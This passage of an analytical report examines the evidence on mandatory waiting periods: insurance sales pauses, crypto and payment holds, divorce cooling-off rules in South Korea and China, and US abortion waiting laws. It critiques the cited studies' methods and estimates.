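The rule could be worthwhile even if many of the lost sales were wanted. On the team's figures, buyers who want the policy value it at about £100 more than they pay, on average. Someone who doesn't need it loses about £340, which is the £375 price minus the tenth that insurers had typically paid back in claims. Customers gain overall if more than about a quarter of the lost sales were unwanted. That seems likely, because many buyers had never thought about GAP insurance before the dealer raised it. Much of the customers' gain is money that dealers and insurers no longer receive,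 so the benefit to society as a whole is smaller. Firms spent £5 to £8 million adapting to the rule and about £1.4 million a year after that.

The pause did little for the people who still bought. In 2022 insurers paid out 4.37% of premiums on dealers' GAP policies, less than half the share that had prompted the rule, according to the FCA's *Reference Case Number*, a reply to a freedom of information request. The Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner's *GAP insurance* (2026) reports that the average premium was £330 and that 1.5% of policyholders claimed in 2022.

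In 2024 the FCA got firms with 80% of the GAP insurance market to suspend sales until they offered better value, after finding that some of them paid out 70% of premiums in commission. It forecast that the changes would save customers around £70 million. The FCA planned to consider during 2026 whether to remove its GAP rules, according to CMS's *Simplification of Insurance Rules and the new ‘SME Watershed’*. A fair-value requirement could serve part of the pause's purpose, but it would not help people who are sold a reasonably priced policy they don't need.

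### Australia's four-day deferral

Australia applies a longer pause to many more kinds of insurance. According to ASIC's *The deferred sales model for add-on insurance* (2021), a Royal Commission into misconduct in finance recommended an industry-wide rule. The commission had found poor-value products and unfair sales practices, and customers who claimed also fared worse than those in other insurance markets. Parliament passed the law in December 2020, and it took effect on 5 October 2021.

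Under Australia's deferred sales model, sellers must wait at least four clear days after a customer commits to the main purchase before selling add-on insurance, in person or online (Australian Treasury, *Deferred sales model for add-on insurance*, 2020). The four days don't start until the customer has received information prescribed by ASIC, the financial regulator (ASIC, 2021). This is sensible because in Imas and colleagues' experiments, an hour's wait helped only people who already knew the terms.

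Lawmakers exempted comprehensive car insurance and products that a financial adviser recommends. Ministers and ASIC can exempt others. The Insurance Council of Australia's *Deferred Sales Model a Win for Insurers, Consumers* recounts insurers' worry that the pause would leave people with too little cover, or none, for their cars and homes. A pause that requires buyers to confirm a purchase is safest where most people would be better off without the product, because buyers may forget to confirm. Forgetting saves them money if the policy is poor value, but could leave them with a ruinous bill if it insures their car.

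Some of these exemptions were due to expire on 5 October 2026, and draft regulations would extend them for five years, according to Bright Law's *Add-on Insurance Deferred Sales Model extension*. The exempt products could serve as a comparison group for measuring the rule's effect, as wheel protection did in Britain. The British estimate of 19% is a poor substitute for an Australian study because the Australian pause is twice as long and applies to products that differ widely in value.

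### The 24-hour pause for buyers of cryptoassets

In October 2023 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) introduced a pause for people investing in cryptoassets, such as bitcoin, with a firm they haven't invested with before. After a customer asks to see an offer they could act on, the firm must wait at least 24 hours before showing it. The firm must then give the options to continue and to leave equal prominence, according to the FCA's *Assessing firms’ compliance with ‘back end’ cryptoasset financial promotions rules*. The customer must also have seen a personalised risk warning and must confirm the request after the wait (Taylor Wessing's *UK rules on promoting cryptoassets*).

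Giving the options equal prominence keeps firms from steering customers who return after the pause, but customers who never reopen the app don't make the investment. This is therefore another rule that requires customers to confirm their decision a second time. The FCA found that every firm it reviewed had introduced the pause, but this doesn't show how many customers failed to return or whether those customers were better off.

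A count of customers who drop out during the 24-hour wait would be hard to interpret, because a volatile price can change enough in that time to put off someone who had no doubts about the risk. The FCA also introduced risk warnings and banned "refer a friend" bonuses at the same time, so comparing sales before and after would mix the effects of all three measures. A better test would randomly give some new customers a longer wait and keep everything else the same. Existing customers can buy immediately, so the pause doesn't prevent later impulsive purchases, just as a handgun waiting period doesn't affect access to guns people already own.

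### Holding suspicious payments

UK rules introduced in 2024 let banks hold some payments they suspect are fraudulent, and Singapore has also created powers to stop suspected scam payments. These holds resemble the pauses above but have to work differently, because in many scams the victim pays willingly, deceived by a fraudster posing as a bank employee, a police officer or a romantic partner.

A delay alone may not help a fraud victim. An impulse to buy insurance fades once the customer leaves the showroom, but a fraudster can keep calling during the hold, explain the delay as part of the plan and coach the victim on how to answer the bank's questions. Asking the victim to confirm the payment again offers little protection either, since the victim may be eager to do so. And if the payment goes through automatically when the hold ends, a victim who does nothing still loses the money.

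A payment hold mainly gives the bank time to review the payment, so its value depends on what the bank does in that time. The bank can call the customer on a number it already has, ask the receiving bank about the account, and check whether other customers have reported the same recipient. It also needs the power to refuse the payment if the customer still insists.

Suppose, for example, a bank holds 100 payments of £5,000 each, 30 of them fraudulent. If the bank simply waits and 27 of the 30 victims confirm their payments, the hold saves £15,000. If the bank makes inquiries during the hold and stops 18 of the frauds, it saves £90,000. The 70 customers making legitimate payments wait just as long in both cases, and some of them could lose a house purchase because of a late payment.

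The number or value of held payments that customers abandon is a poor measure of success. It includes genuine payments that customers gave up on, and it doesn't show whether victims then paid the fraudster from another bank or in cryptoassets. A useful evaluation would track each customer's total fraud losses across all banks and payment methods. It could compare customers whose payments were just suspicious enough to be held with those whose payments fell just short, since the two groups should be similar.

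## Divorce cooling-off periods in South Korea and China

When an act needs two people's consent, a waiting period gives either of them more time to back out. South Korea and China both make couples wait before they can divorce by agreement, and divorces fell in both countries after the waits were introduced. Some of the couples behind that fall chose to stay together, and others divorced a few months later. In other couples, one spouse wanted to leave and the other blocked the divorce.

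### How the two rules work

In South Korea, a spouse whose partner refuses a divorce must prove fault in court. Couples who agree only need a court to confirm that they both want the divorce. Until 2005, they could file and divorce within a few hours, or by the next day at the latest, according to Lee's *Projection Bias in Divorce* (2010). The Seoul Family Court introduced a one-week wait in March 2005 and lengthened it to three weeks a year later. Other courts then set their own waiting periods, and many shortened them for couples who took counselling. The court in Pohang required a three-month wait but waived it for couples who took counselling. By May 2008, 46 of the country's 54 courts had a waiting period.

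A national law replaced these local rules on 22 June 2008. Both spouses must attend a guidance session at the family court, which may also recommend counselling, according to the law firm Chakwon. Couples with minor children wait three months, and other couples wait one month. A judge can shorten or waive the wait in urgent cases, such as domestic violence.

China's rule is Article 1077 of its Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2021. Before then, couples who agreed to divorce could do so at a registration office on the same day, as *Internet Use and Better-Informed Divorce in China* (2023) notes. Chambers' *Family Law 2026*, a guide for lawyers, describes the new procedure, which has three steps:

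1. The couple apply for a divorce at the registration office.
2. For the next 30 days, either spouse can withdraw the application without the other's consent.
3. In the 30 days after that, both spouses must return together to ask for the divorce certificate. If they don't, the application lapses.

A couple who miss the second visit have to apply again and wait another 30 days. Doing nothing therefore ends the application, as it ends an insurance sale under the British pause. The article covers only divorces by agreement, so a spouse who sues for divorce doesn't have to go through these steps.

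### Postponed and avoided divorces in South Korea

A wait that only postpones divorces still lowers the count for a while. Suppose 100 couples divorce each month in a town that then introduces a one-month wait. Nobody divorces in the first month, and 100 couples divorce in every month after that. The first year's total falls from 1,200 to 1,100 even though no couple has changed its mind. If 5 couples in every 100 do change their minds, the monthly count settles at 95. Researchers need data that run well past the end of the first waits to tell whether the rule prevents divorces or only postpones them.

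Lee used monthly records from the 54 courts between January 2003 and December 2008. Because the courts adopted waiting periods at different times, he could use the same kind of regression that Luca and colleagues used for handgun waits, allowing for either shocks common to all courts in a month or a separate curved trend for each court. He estimated the effects on both completed divorces and the filing rate to distinguish between possible mechanisms. Fewer couples should file if the burden of waiting deters them, but if they cool down or learn something during the wait, just as many should file and fewer should complete the divorce.

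Filings didn't change significantly, but completed divorces fell by 4.7%. Lee attributes this to projection bias, the tendency to assume that a passing feeling will last. But his test can't fully rule out the burden of the process as a cause, because some couples may file and then find the later steps too much trouble. Filings also rose by about 4% in the two months before a court's wait began, so some couples were evidently trying to avoid it.

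His estimates over time are more consistent with postponement than his conclusion suggests. Divorces were about 11% lower in the month a court adopted its wait, 4% lower over the next six months and 3% lower after that. The reductions in the first seven months add up to about 11 days' worth of divorces. A delay averaging 11 days would produce the same shortfall even if it prevented no divorces, and most of these courts imposed waits of one to four weeks.

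Only the later 3% is evidence of avoided divorces, and that figure includes the second half of 2008, when the longer national wait was reducing divorces. The 4.7% may also be too high, because it comes from a two-way fixed effects regression, in which a recovery at the early courts would make the falls at the later ones look larger than they were.

Lee estimates that the national rule cut divorces by about 20% overall, and by about 21% in eight courts that had no wait before it. But his data end six months after the rule began, so delay alone could explain the whole estimated fall. Over six months, a three-month wait pushes half of the divorces among couples with children past the end of the data, and a one-month wait does the same to a sixth of the others. If half of the couples had children (a share invented for illustration), delay alone would cut the six-month total by a third.

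The same problem affects Lee's most striking result, that divorces fell most in August and September and not at all from November to March. He suggested that hot, humid weather makes people more likely to divorce on impulse. But the national rule began in late June 2008, so postponed divorces were missing from July, August and September of that year, and the first couples with children had finished waiting by October. This delay is a simpler explanation than the weather for the large falls in August and September, though it doesn't explain the smaller ones from April to June.

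*The Impact of a Mandatory Cooling-off Period on Divorce* (Lee, 2013), the published version of the study, again reports fewer divorces and no significant change in filings. *Between Calm and Passion* (Wie and Kim, 2015) provides better evidence that some couples stayed married. Using difference-in-differences, it finds that completed divorces fell by about 9% and that the drop lasted over the long run. More couples also cancelled their filings, which delay alone would not cause.

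Wie and Kim found no response to the waiting period among couples who had already separated or had conclusive grounds for divorce. This suggests that the wait prevents divorces by giving couples time to reconsider, since the trouble of waiting and returning to court should discourage separated couples too. The evidence is not decisive, because couples who have already moved apart may be determined enough to put up with almost any burden. The Korean wait probably prevents some divorces, but a lasting fall of 5 to 9% is more plausible than one of 20%.

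### Two figures for the same quarter in China

China registered 296,000 divorces in the first quarter of 2021, when the new rule took effect. Press reports put the fall at either about 70% or 51.6%, depending on which earlier quarter they used for comparison.

| Comparison quarter | Registered divorces | Fall to 296,000 |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2019 | just over 1 million | 71% |
| January–March 2020 | 612,000 | 51.6% |
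| October–December 2020 | 1.06 million | 72% |

The 51.6% comes from Wang (2021), in *Divorces Fall by Half in China After ‘Cooling Off’ Rule Takes Effect*, and the other two percentages appear in Sixth Tone's *‘Cool-Off Period’ Greatly Lowered Divorce Rate, China Says* (2021). The 1.06 million is from the end of 2020, though it is sometimes mistaken for a figure from early that year. Early 2020 is a poor baseline because pandemic lockdowns cut marriage registrations to 1.557 million in the first quarter, according to Belge (2026), in *China’s first-quarter marriage registrations fall to near pandemic-era low*, and presumably kept couples from divorcing too.

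The first quarter of 2021 is also a poor measure of the rule's effect, whatever the baseline. A couple who applied on 1 January couldn't divorce until the end of the month, so offices completed hardly any divorces in January. Sixth Tone also reports that many couples in big cities hurried to divorce in late December to avoid the wait. Nationally, this rush looks small. There were 1.06 million divorces in the last quarter of 2020, only slightly more than the average of 1.03 million for the two middle quarters, calculated by subtracting the first and last quarters from the annual total. But couples catching up after the lockdowns may have raised the middle quarters, which would make the rush look smaller than it was.

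A fairer comparison leaves out the first quarter of each year. From April to December, registered divorces fell 41%, from 3.12 million in 2020 to 1.85 million in 2021. In a 2023 study, Hao Dong similarly found that registered divorces were 33 to 42% lower in each quarter of 2021 than in the previous three years.

### The yearly figures

The figures in the table below are in millions of couples. The divorce figures up to 2020 come from *The Impact of Divorce Cooling-Off Period on Registered Divorces* (Zheng, Niu and Chen, 2024) and Global Times (2021). Those for 2021 come from the Ministry of Civil Affairs' annual statistical bulletin, *2021 年民政事业发展统计公报*. Those for later years come from *China ends 9-year decline in new marriages in 2023* (South China Morning Post), *China records 6.1m marriage registrations in 2024, down by 20.5% year-on-year* (Li, 2025), *China records 6.1m marriage registrations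 in 2024* (Cheng, 2025) and *2025* (CGTN, 2026). The court figures for 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2024 are total divorces minus registered divorces.

| Year | Registered divorces | Court divorces | All divorces | Marriages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3.81 | – | – | – |
| 2019 | 4.05 | 0.65 | 4.70 | 9.27 |
| 2020 | 3.74 | 0.60 | 4.34 | 8.14 |
| 2021 | 2.14 | 0.70 | 2.84 | 7.64 |
| 2022 | 2.10 | 0.78 | 2.88 | 6.83 |
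| 2023 | 2.59 | 1.02 | 3.61 | 7.68 |
| 2024 | 2.62 | 0.89 | 3.51 | 6.11 |
| 2025 | 2.74 | – | – | 6.76 |

Couples in China registered 2.08 million divorces in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China’s marriage rate in third quarter tumbles to 18-year low* (2026). At that pace, the 2026 total would be close to 2025's.

### The estimate of 2.6 million fewer divorces a year

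Zheng and colleagues estimate that China's cooling-off rule reduced registered divorces by 2.6 million a year. The official figures don't support an effect of that size. Registered divorces fell by only 1.95 million between the highest year, 2019, and the lowest, 2022. If the estimate were right, couples would have registered an average of about 4.9 million divorces a year from 2021 to 2023 without the rule, a fifth more than in the record year of 2019.

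The error comes from the national regression, which uses only seven yearly observations, from 2017 to 2023, to estimate seven coefficients: a constant and the effects of the rule, economic output, inflation, population, urbanisation and income. Such a model can fit the data perfectly whatever the true causes are, just as a straight line can pass through any two points. This leaves no variation for estimating uncertainty, so the reported statistical significance is meaningless. The regression also gives the rule a value of 0.5 for 2020, before it took effect, so the model attributes part of any fall in divorce during the pandemic to the rule.

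Zheng and colleagues concede that the national result may lack statistical validity, and offer two checks using provincial data. The first estimates the effect separately for each of the 31 provinces and adds the results, which again gives 2.6 million. But each provincial model also has seven observations and seven coefficients. The Henan model implies that the rule prevented 278,000 divorces a year, though the province never registered more than 313,000 in any year of the data. The second check pools the provinces in one regression and finds 43,530 fewer divorces per province, or 1.35 million across all 31, about half of the headline estimate.

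The pooled figure is more believable. It is fairly close to 1.58 million, the difference between the averages for 2017 to 2019 and 2021 to 2023. However, it is still a before-and-after comparison, because the rule began in every province on the same day. *The divorce cooling-off period in China*, by Zhang and Zhang, mentions that China tested a cooling-off period in some regions before the national law. Comparing those regions with their neighbours would be a better test, provided officials didn't choose the pilot areas because their divorce rates were unusual.

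### How much of the fall lasted

Postponement can explain only a small part of the fall in China's divorces. A delay of one to two months moves between a twelfth and a sixth of a year's divorces into the next year, or 0.3 to 0.6 million at the 2020 level, and lowers the annual count only in the first year. Registered divorces fell by 1.6 million in 2021 and fell slightly more in 2022.

Some couples went to court instead. There were 1.45 million fewer registered divorces in 2023 than in 2019 but about 0.36 million more court divorces, which offset roughly a quarter of the fall. In 2024 they offset about a sixth. The increase in court divorces was much smaller in 2021, perhaps because lawsuits take time. Counting only registered divorces therefore overstates the rule's effect, although some of the extra court divorces may have other causes, such as a backlog from the pandemic.

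Registered divorces rose by 23% in 2023, and marriages rose by 12%. Pandemic restrictions had probably held down both in 2022. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the rule may be losing its effect, which could happen if couples who let one application lapse later made another. But a cooling-off period for divorce can't explain the rise in marriages. Registered divorces have kept rising slowly since, with 1.27 million, 1.33 million and 1.38 million in the first halves of 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to Global Times' *China registers 3.275 million marriages in H1, down 264,000 year-on-year* (2026).

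In 2024 the total number of divorces was still 25% below its 2019 level. Some of this decline would probably have happened without the rule, because fewer people were marrying. More than 50 million couples married in the five years before 2019, compared with fewer than 40 million in the five years before 2024. But the drop in marriages was gradual, so it can't explain why divorces suddenly fell by about 40% in 2021. Divorces had also been rising until 2019, even though marriages peaked in 2013.

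The effect also varied widely by place. Registered divorces in Fujian province fell 41%, from 93,403 in 2020 to 54,643 in 2021, according to the Fujian Bureau of Statistics. In Guangzhou they fell only 11%, from 24,919 to 22,118, and by 2023 they had risen to 27,647, higher than before the rule (Guangzhou Bureau of Statistics' *Marriage Registration and Divorce Registration*). One possible reason for the smaller drop is that couples in Guangzhou already faced long queues for an appointment, so another 30 days would have changed little.

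China's rule very likely caused most of the sudden fall in registered divorces in 2021, but its lasting effect on all divorces is probably smaller than the 25% gap in 2024. The lasting effect still seems larger than the Korean one, possibly because a Chinese application lapses unless both spouses return together within a 30-day window, so one reluctant or disorganised spouse can stop it.

### One spouse's power to stop the divorce

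A Chinese spouse could always block a registered divorce by refusing to apply. Since 2021, either spouse can also stop the divorce after applying, by withdrawing the application or missing the second visit. Suppose 100 couples apply, then only the husband changes his mind in 10 couples and only the wife does in another 10. The rule stops 20 divorces, although one spouse in each of those marriages still wants to leave. The official statistics would show the same fall if all 20 couples had reconciled.

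The less eager spouse can also use this power to bargain, for instance by demanding a larger share of the savings in return for coming back to the office. The couple's finances remain tied together in the meantime. In China Daily's *Couples seeking divorce given some breathing space* (2021), an interviewee named Chen asks whether one spouse becomes liable if the other borrows a large sum during the 30 days. She wants the authorities to list the circumstances in which a couple can divorce immediately.

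The most serious objection is that an abused spouse who has persuaded the abuser to agree to a divorce must then keep the abuser from backing out for at least 30 days, often while living in the same home. Critics on Chinese social media raised this danger, and many had called the wait "ridiculous" when the Civil Code passed in 2020, according to Sixth Tone's *Pre-Divorce ‘Cool-Off Period’ Finds Scant Support in China*. In a 2022 article that Zheng and colleagues cite, Haiyuan Zhou argues that the rules do too little to reduce the risk of domestic violence.

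State media present the rule as a limit on haste rather than on freedom. In China Daily, Hu says the rule aims to make couples "think twice". One woman who consulted Hu about ten times during her wait still divorced, but told Hu that the delay had helped her end the marriage calmly. Another woman, in Shenzhen, told Sixth Tone that the wait was completely unnecessary and that a month might only increase people's pain. These accounts show that the delay can help some people and hurt others, but not how common either outcome is.

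Defenders can also point out that a victim may sue for divorce without a cooling-off period. How much this protects victims depends on how quickly judges hear such cases and how often they grant a divorce. More people are divorcing through the courts, but the figures count only divorces that courts granted or mediated. They leave out petitions that judges refused and victims who couldn't afford to sue, and they don't show how many cases involved violence.

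South Korea's wait is somewhat less worrying because judges can waive it for victims of abuse. If the conclusive grounds that Wie and Kim considered included abuse, their results also suggest that the wait seldom stopped abused spouses from divorcing, though it may have delayed them. But even a short delay can be dangerous, and neither they nor Lee report an estimate of violence during the wait.

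In *How “Cooling Off” Periods Endanger The Vulnerable*, Mostow (2025) draws on the laws of the 50 US states to argue that mandatory separation periods endanger vulnerable people, and that no empirical evidence shows they prevent impulsive divorces. The Korean studies do provide some evidence that a delay can prevent divorces. However, the American laws she studies require couples to live apart, often for much longer than the Korean or Chinese waits, so her criticism doesn't apply directly to the Korean and Chinese rules, nor do the Korean results apply directly to the American ones.

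Fewer divorces are a benefit only if the couples would have regretted divorcing. *Internet Use and Better-Informed Divorce in China* argues that many divorces are considered decisions by people who have learned about better alternatives, so a wait may keep them in bad marriages and leave women in particular worse off. Its data end in 2016, before the rule existed, so it doesn't test this directly. Researchers could measure regret by counting couples who divorce and later remarry each other. If the wait mainly stops impulsive divorces, such remarriages should become rarer as a share of divorces. Researchers would also need to ask both spouses in couples who withdrew their applications whether they were glad they stayed married.

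China could reduce the harm by copying South Korea's exemption for violence, although victims would need a quick way to show an official that they were in danger. It could also let the divorce take effect after 30 days unless both spouses asked to stop it, so that neither could use the wait to keep the other in the marriage. But a spouse who had agreed under pressure could then no longer withdraw alone, so the law would need a separate remedy for coercion. South Korea's Civil Act already lets a spouse revoke a divorce that resulted from fraud or duress.

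## Abortion waiting periods

Having to wait for an abortion can make it more expensive, more complicated or unavailable, because laws and clinics limit how late in pregnancy they allow one, whereas a couple who have to wait a month for a divorce can still get the same divorce. American researchers have studied abortion waiting periods closely, partly because some states require an extra trip to the clinic and others do not. Comparing the two kinds of law is the best real-world test so far of whether a wait changes people's minds or just makes it harder to go through with a decision.

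### What the laws require

A typical state law requires a woman seeking an abortion to wait, usually for 24 hours, after she is told how far her pregnancy has progressed, the risks of abortion and of childbirth, and the help available to parents. Myers (2021), in *Cooling off or Burdened?*, counts 26 states with such waits in 2020, ranging from 18 to 72 hours.

About half of these states required the woman to receive the information in person, so she had to visit the clinic twice. Myers calls these "two-trip" laws. Under a "one-trip" law, the clinic can give the information by phone, post or internet. A 24-hour wait gives a woman the same time to think under either law, but a two-trip law may also require a second day off work, a second babysitter and a second long drive.

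*Spatial dimensions of telemedicine and abortion access*, an interview study, describes a woman from Idaho who drove five hours to Salt Lake City when she could have reached an Idaho clinic in two. Utah had a 72-hour wait, but she could attend the information visit by telemedicine, whereas Idaho's rules would have meant more appointments.

### What the wait is for

Supporters say the wait gives women information and time to consider it. Utah governor Gary Herbert said it would let a woman "fully weigh her options", and Oklahoma governor Mary Fallin stressed that women "can't take back" the decision to have an abortion. Many supporters also want to protect the fetus. When South Dakota governor Dennis Daugaard signed a 72-hour wait, he spoke of "reducing abortion by encouraging consideration of other alternatives".

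Opponents reply that most women have decided before they contact a clinic, and that doctors must already obtain informed consent. The only other common procedure with a similar wait is sterilisation paid for by Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The federal judge who blocked Tennessee's law in 2020 called the idea that women need to calm down first "highly insulting and paternalistic".

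The two sides disagree mainly about q, the share of acts that are harmful in the first section's accounting formula. Someone who regards every abortion as the loss of a life puts q close to one and sees fewer abortions as a success, whether women changed their minds or couldn't afford the second trip. If only abortions that women would later regret count as harmful, q is small, and preventing a woman from getting an abortion she wanted is a harm caused by the wait. Research can't settle that disagreement. But supporters who defend the wait as time to reflect need evidence that women reflect and decide differently.

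The Supreme Court had almost no such evidence when it upheld Pennsylvania's 24-hour wait in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in 1992, because judges had struck down most earlier waits before anyone could study them. The Court ruled that states could not place an "undue burden", meaning a substantial obstacle, on women seeking abortions, but it thought the wait "surely a small cost to impose".

### Mississippi in the 1990s

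Mississippi began enforcing a 24-hour wait in August 1992, and its clinics took the law to require two visits. Joyce, Henshaw and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of waiting periods in *The Impact of State Mandatory Counseling and Waiting Period Laws on Abortion* (2009), a report for the Guttmacher Institute, which supports abortion rights. They found the clearest evidence in Mississippi, but Joyce and Henshaw had done much of that research themselves.

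The first study, by Althaus and Henshaw, compared Mississippi before and after its law took effect. Clinics there performed 22% fewer abortions than expected. But 17% more residents went to Tennessee or Alabama, and fewer women came in from other states, so the researchers estimated that the law stopped 11 to 13% of the women who would otherwise have had an abortion. Counting only the abortions performed in Mississippi would have made the effect look nearly twice as large.

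Joyce, Henshaw and Skatrud then compared Mississippi with South Carolina and Georgia. In the year after the law took effect, the abortion rate fell by 16% among Mississippi residents, 5% in South Carolina and 3% in Georgia. After allowing for women who probably went to Louisiana, which did not record where its patients came from, they estimated that the law reduced the rate by about 10%.

A third study, by Joyce and Kaestner, compared Mississippi women whose nearest clinic was in the state with those who lived closer to a clinic in another state and could easily avoid the law. Among women whose nearest clinic was in Mississippi, the share of abortions in the second trimester (after about 12 weeks) rose by 45% relative to the other group, and the average abortion took place four days later in the pregnancy.

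These studies reached the same result using different comparisons, which makes it more credible. The fall in abortions was also larger among women who had not finished high school, as expected if the waiting period made abortions harder to get. The result may not apply elsewhere, since Mississippi is a poor, rural state with few clinics.

South Carolina's 1995 law, by contrast, required counselling but a wait of only one hour, so a woman could complete everything in one visit. Joyce and Kaestner found no effect on when teenagers had abortions or on whether they left the state, but their samples were small, so they could have missed a modest effect. An hour was enough to change choices about dull work in Imas and colleagues' experiments, but most women deciding about a pregnancy have already thought about it.

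Joyce and colleagues concluded that waiting periods with counselling by phone, post or internet had no measurable effect beyond postponing some abortions. That finding was tentative in 2009, because the largest multi-state study they reviewed covered 1974 to 1997, and a waiting period was in force in only 3% of its observations.

### Tennessee's 48-hour law

Tennessee adopted a two-trip law in May 2015. It required women to receive in-person counselling from a doctor and then wait at least 48 hours, not counting the day of the visit. All the neighbouring states already had waits, so women could not avoid one as easily as Mississippi's residents had in 1992.

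Lindo and Pineda-Torres (2019), in *New Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Waiting Periods for Abortion*, compared Tennessee residents with women in 26 other states up to 2016, and in 12 states up to 2017. Before Tennessee's waiting period law, between 6 and 7% of its residents' abortions were in the second trimester, a little over half the share in the comparison states. The share had risen to about 11% by 2016. After subtracting the changes elsewhere, they estimate that the law raised the share by 3.2 to 4.9 percentage points, or 48 to 73%. When they repeated the analysis as if each of the other states had adopted the law instead, none showed as large a rise.

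The percentage increase is so large partly because Tennessee started from a low level. In a state that started at 11%, a rise of four percentage points would be an increase of about 36%.

The effect on the total number of abortions is much less certain. Lindo and Pineda-Torres describe a fall of 14 to 17%, but the coefficients in their table correspond to 12 to 14%. Falls of that size are not statistically significant in the test that compares Tennessee with the other states (p is about 0.2). Oddly, the estimated fall was larger in 2015 (12 to 16%), when the law was in force for only part of the year, than in 2016 (6 to 11%), when it applied throughout.

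Gaps in the records may explain some of this. About 550 Tennessee residents a year had abortions in Georgia, which shared its figures with Tennessee in 2014 and 2016 but not in 2015. The 2016 total is therefore more complete than the 2015 total.

Lindo and Pineda-Torres also estimate what the law cost women. The extra appointment raised clinic fees by $25 to $70. Transport, lost wages and childcare brought the cost to as much as $256. A five-week delay could add another $673, because later procedures are more expensive and fewer clinics offer them, for a worst-case total of $929. Three quarters of American abortion patients have low incomes, and one Tennessee patient told researchers she had taken out a payday loan to cover the extra travel and childcare.

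Lindo had worked as an expert witness in litigation about this law, and he and Pineda-Torres state that they did the research afterwards.

### Comparing one-trip and two-trip laws

Myers used changes in waiting-period laws across the country between 1992 and 2018 to estimate the effects of one-trip and two-trip laws separately. Her regression otherwise resembles the one Luca and colleagues used for handgun waits. For births, she used the following year's figures to allow for the length of pregnancy.

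| Estimated change | One-trip laws | Two-trip laws |
|---|---|---|
| Abortions among residents | +0.7% | −8.9% |
| Abortions performed in the state | −1.1% | −10.2% |
| Share of abortions at 13 weeks or later | −1.4% | +19.1% |
| Births | +0.5% | +1.5% |

The figures for births and abortions fit together reasonably well. There were 13.7 abortions and 64.5 births a year per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44. If every abortion that the two-trip laws prevented had led to a birth, births would have risen by

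0.089 × 13.7 / 64.5 ≈ 1.9%

The estimate of 1.5% suggests that roughly three quarters did. Miscarriages, more careful contraception and abortions that nobody recorded could account for the rest.

The third row shows a 19% increase in the share of all abortions that take place in the second trimester, though Myers describes it as a 19% increase in second-trimester abortions. That share rises even if nobody is delayed, because the laws also reduce the number of early abortions. If the total fell by 10.2%, the number of second-trimester abortions rose by only about 7% (1.191 × 0.898 ≈ 1.07).

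Myers still finds a fall in abortions, of between 5.5% and 13.5%, when she uses a different data source or leaves out some or all of the control variables. Her results for births and delay vary more. Without any controls, births rise by 3% under both kinds of law, and the share of second-trimester abortions falls slightly under two-trip laws. With controls for demographics alone, that share rises by 6% rather than 19%. In the states and years for which she has all three measures, births rise by only 0.7%.

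A two-trip law therefore very probably reduces abortions by about a tenth, which is close to the estimate from Mississippi. It probably also delays some of the abortions that still take place, as happened in Mississippi and Tennessee, but the national figure of 19% is not a reliable estimate of how many.

### Whether the fall reflects burden or changed minds

Myers concludes that the laws work by making abortions harder to get, partly because only two-trip laws clearly reduce abortions. If women only needed time to reflect, one-trip laws should have a similar effect.

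She then compares births to women under 30 by their county's distance from a clinic, which should affect the burden of travel but not how women reflect on the decision. Two-trip laws raised births by 2.3% in the quarter of counties closest to a clinic, 2.8% in the second quarter of counties, 4.9% in the third, and 7.8% in the farthest. One-trip laws showed no such pattern.

Finally, Myers compares richer and poorer counties. People tend to have more children when the economy is good, so she argues that if waiting periods work by giving women time to reconsider, births should rise more in prosperous places. If they work by making abortions harder to get, births should rise more in poor places. Births rose by 4.5% in the poorest quarter of counties and 1.6% in the least poor quarter. They also rose more where unemployment was high.

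The comparison by poverty is weaker than it looks, because a percentage change in births depends on how common abortion was to begin with. Suppose two hypothetical counties each have 1,000 births a year, but the poor one has 300 abortions and the rich one 100. If a wait changes the minds of 10% of women seeking abortions in each county, births rise by 3% in the poor county and 1% in the rich one. This resembles Myers's result, even though the example assumes no difference in burden. The same problem affects her finding that births rose more among Black and Hispanic women than among white women.

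The pattern by distance is better evidence, because abortion tends to be rarer far from a clinic, so this problem would work in the opposite direction. But the estimate for the farthest counties is suspiciously large, which makes the direction of the pattern more believable than its size. At national birth and abortion rates for women under 30, the law would have to prevent about 30% of their abortions to raise births by 7.8%.

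Comparing one-trip and two-trip laws does not isolate the effect of travel. A two-trip law may also give women more opportunity to change their minds, because a conversation at a clinic may influence a woman more than a recorded message, and finding a second appointment often makes the real wait much longer than the legal one.

One of Myers's results is also hard to explain by burden alone. She estimates that one-trip laws with waits longer than 24 hours reduced abortions by 5.6%, even though a longer wait under these laws requires no extra travel. If the estimate is right, time alone has some effect. But it depends on recent changes in three states, Alabama, North Carolina and Oklahoma, and Myers considers the matching estimate for births implausibly large. She warns that it is too early to judge how much the length of the wait matters.

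Burden and doubt can also combine. A woman who is fairly sure may go ahead if the clinic is ten minutes away but give up if returning means another six-hour drive. Myers's data would show this as an effect of distance, even though she might say she had changed her mind.

### What women in Utah said

In 2012 Utah became the first state to enforce a 72-hour wait. For *Utah's 72-Hour Waiting Period for Abortion*, Roberts, Turok and Belusa (2016) surveyed 500 women at the required information visit, before they received any counselling, and interviewed 309 of them again three weeks later.

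| Situation after three weeks | Women |
|---|---|
| Had an abortion | 267 (86%) |
| No longer wanted one | 25 (8%) |
| Had miscarried or had not been pregnant | 8 (3%) |
| Still trying to get one | 7 (2%) |
| Still deciding | 1 |
| Past the clinic's time limit because of the wait | 1 |

The 8% overstates how many minds the wait changed. Excluding those still trying to get an abortion, 27 women remained pregnant. At the start, 11 of them had said they preferred to have the baby, 9 had preferred an abortion but felt conflicted, and 7 had preferred an abortion and felt sure. So at most 16 women, or about 5% of those interviewed, initially preferred an abortion and then stopped seeking one, and some of them would have done so without the law.

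Supporters of waiting periods can interpret the same figures differently. In *Utah's 72-hour waiting period prevents abortions*, Secular Pro-Life argues that a 24-hour wait might not have been long enough for a woman who cancelled about two days after her information visit. A pause also seems most valuable for the 11 women who came to a clinic although they would rather have had the baby. Roberts and colleagues reply that clinics already encourage conflicted women to take more time, so a law for everyone adds little. That depends on whether clinics reliably notice who is conflicted.

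The study had no comparison group. In earlier research, 2 to 7% of women who came to clinics with little or no wait did not have the abortion, compared with 14% in Utah after three weeks. The difference could reflect an effect of Utah's rules, but the women and clinics also differed, and some of the Utah women who had not had an abortion were still trying to get one.

Of the 34 women who were still pregnant, 24 said they had changed their minds and 16 mentioned the cost of the procedure, so at least 6 gave both reasons. More than half said, in their own words, that they just couldn't go through with it. A few said that someone they knew had unexpectedly offered support, a good example of new information arriving during a wait.

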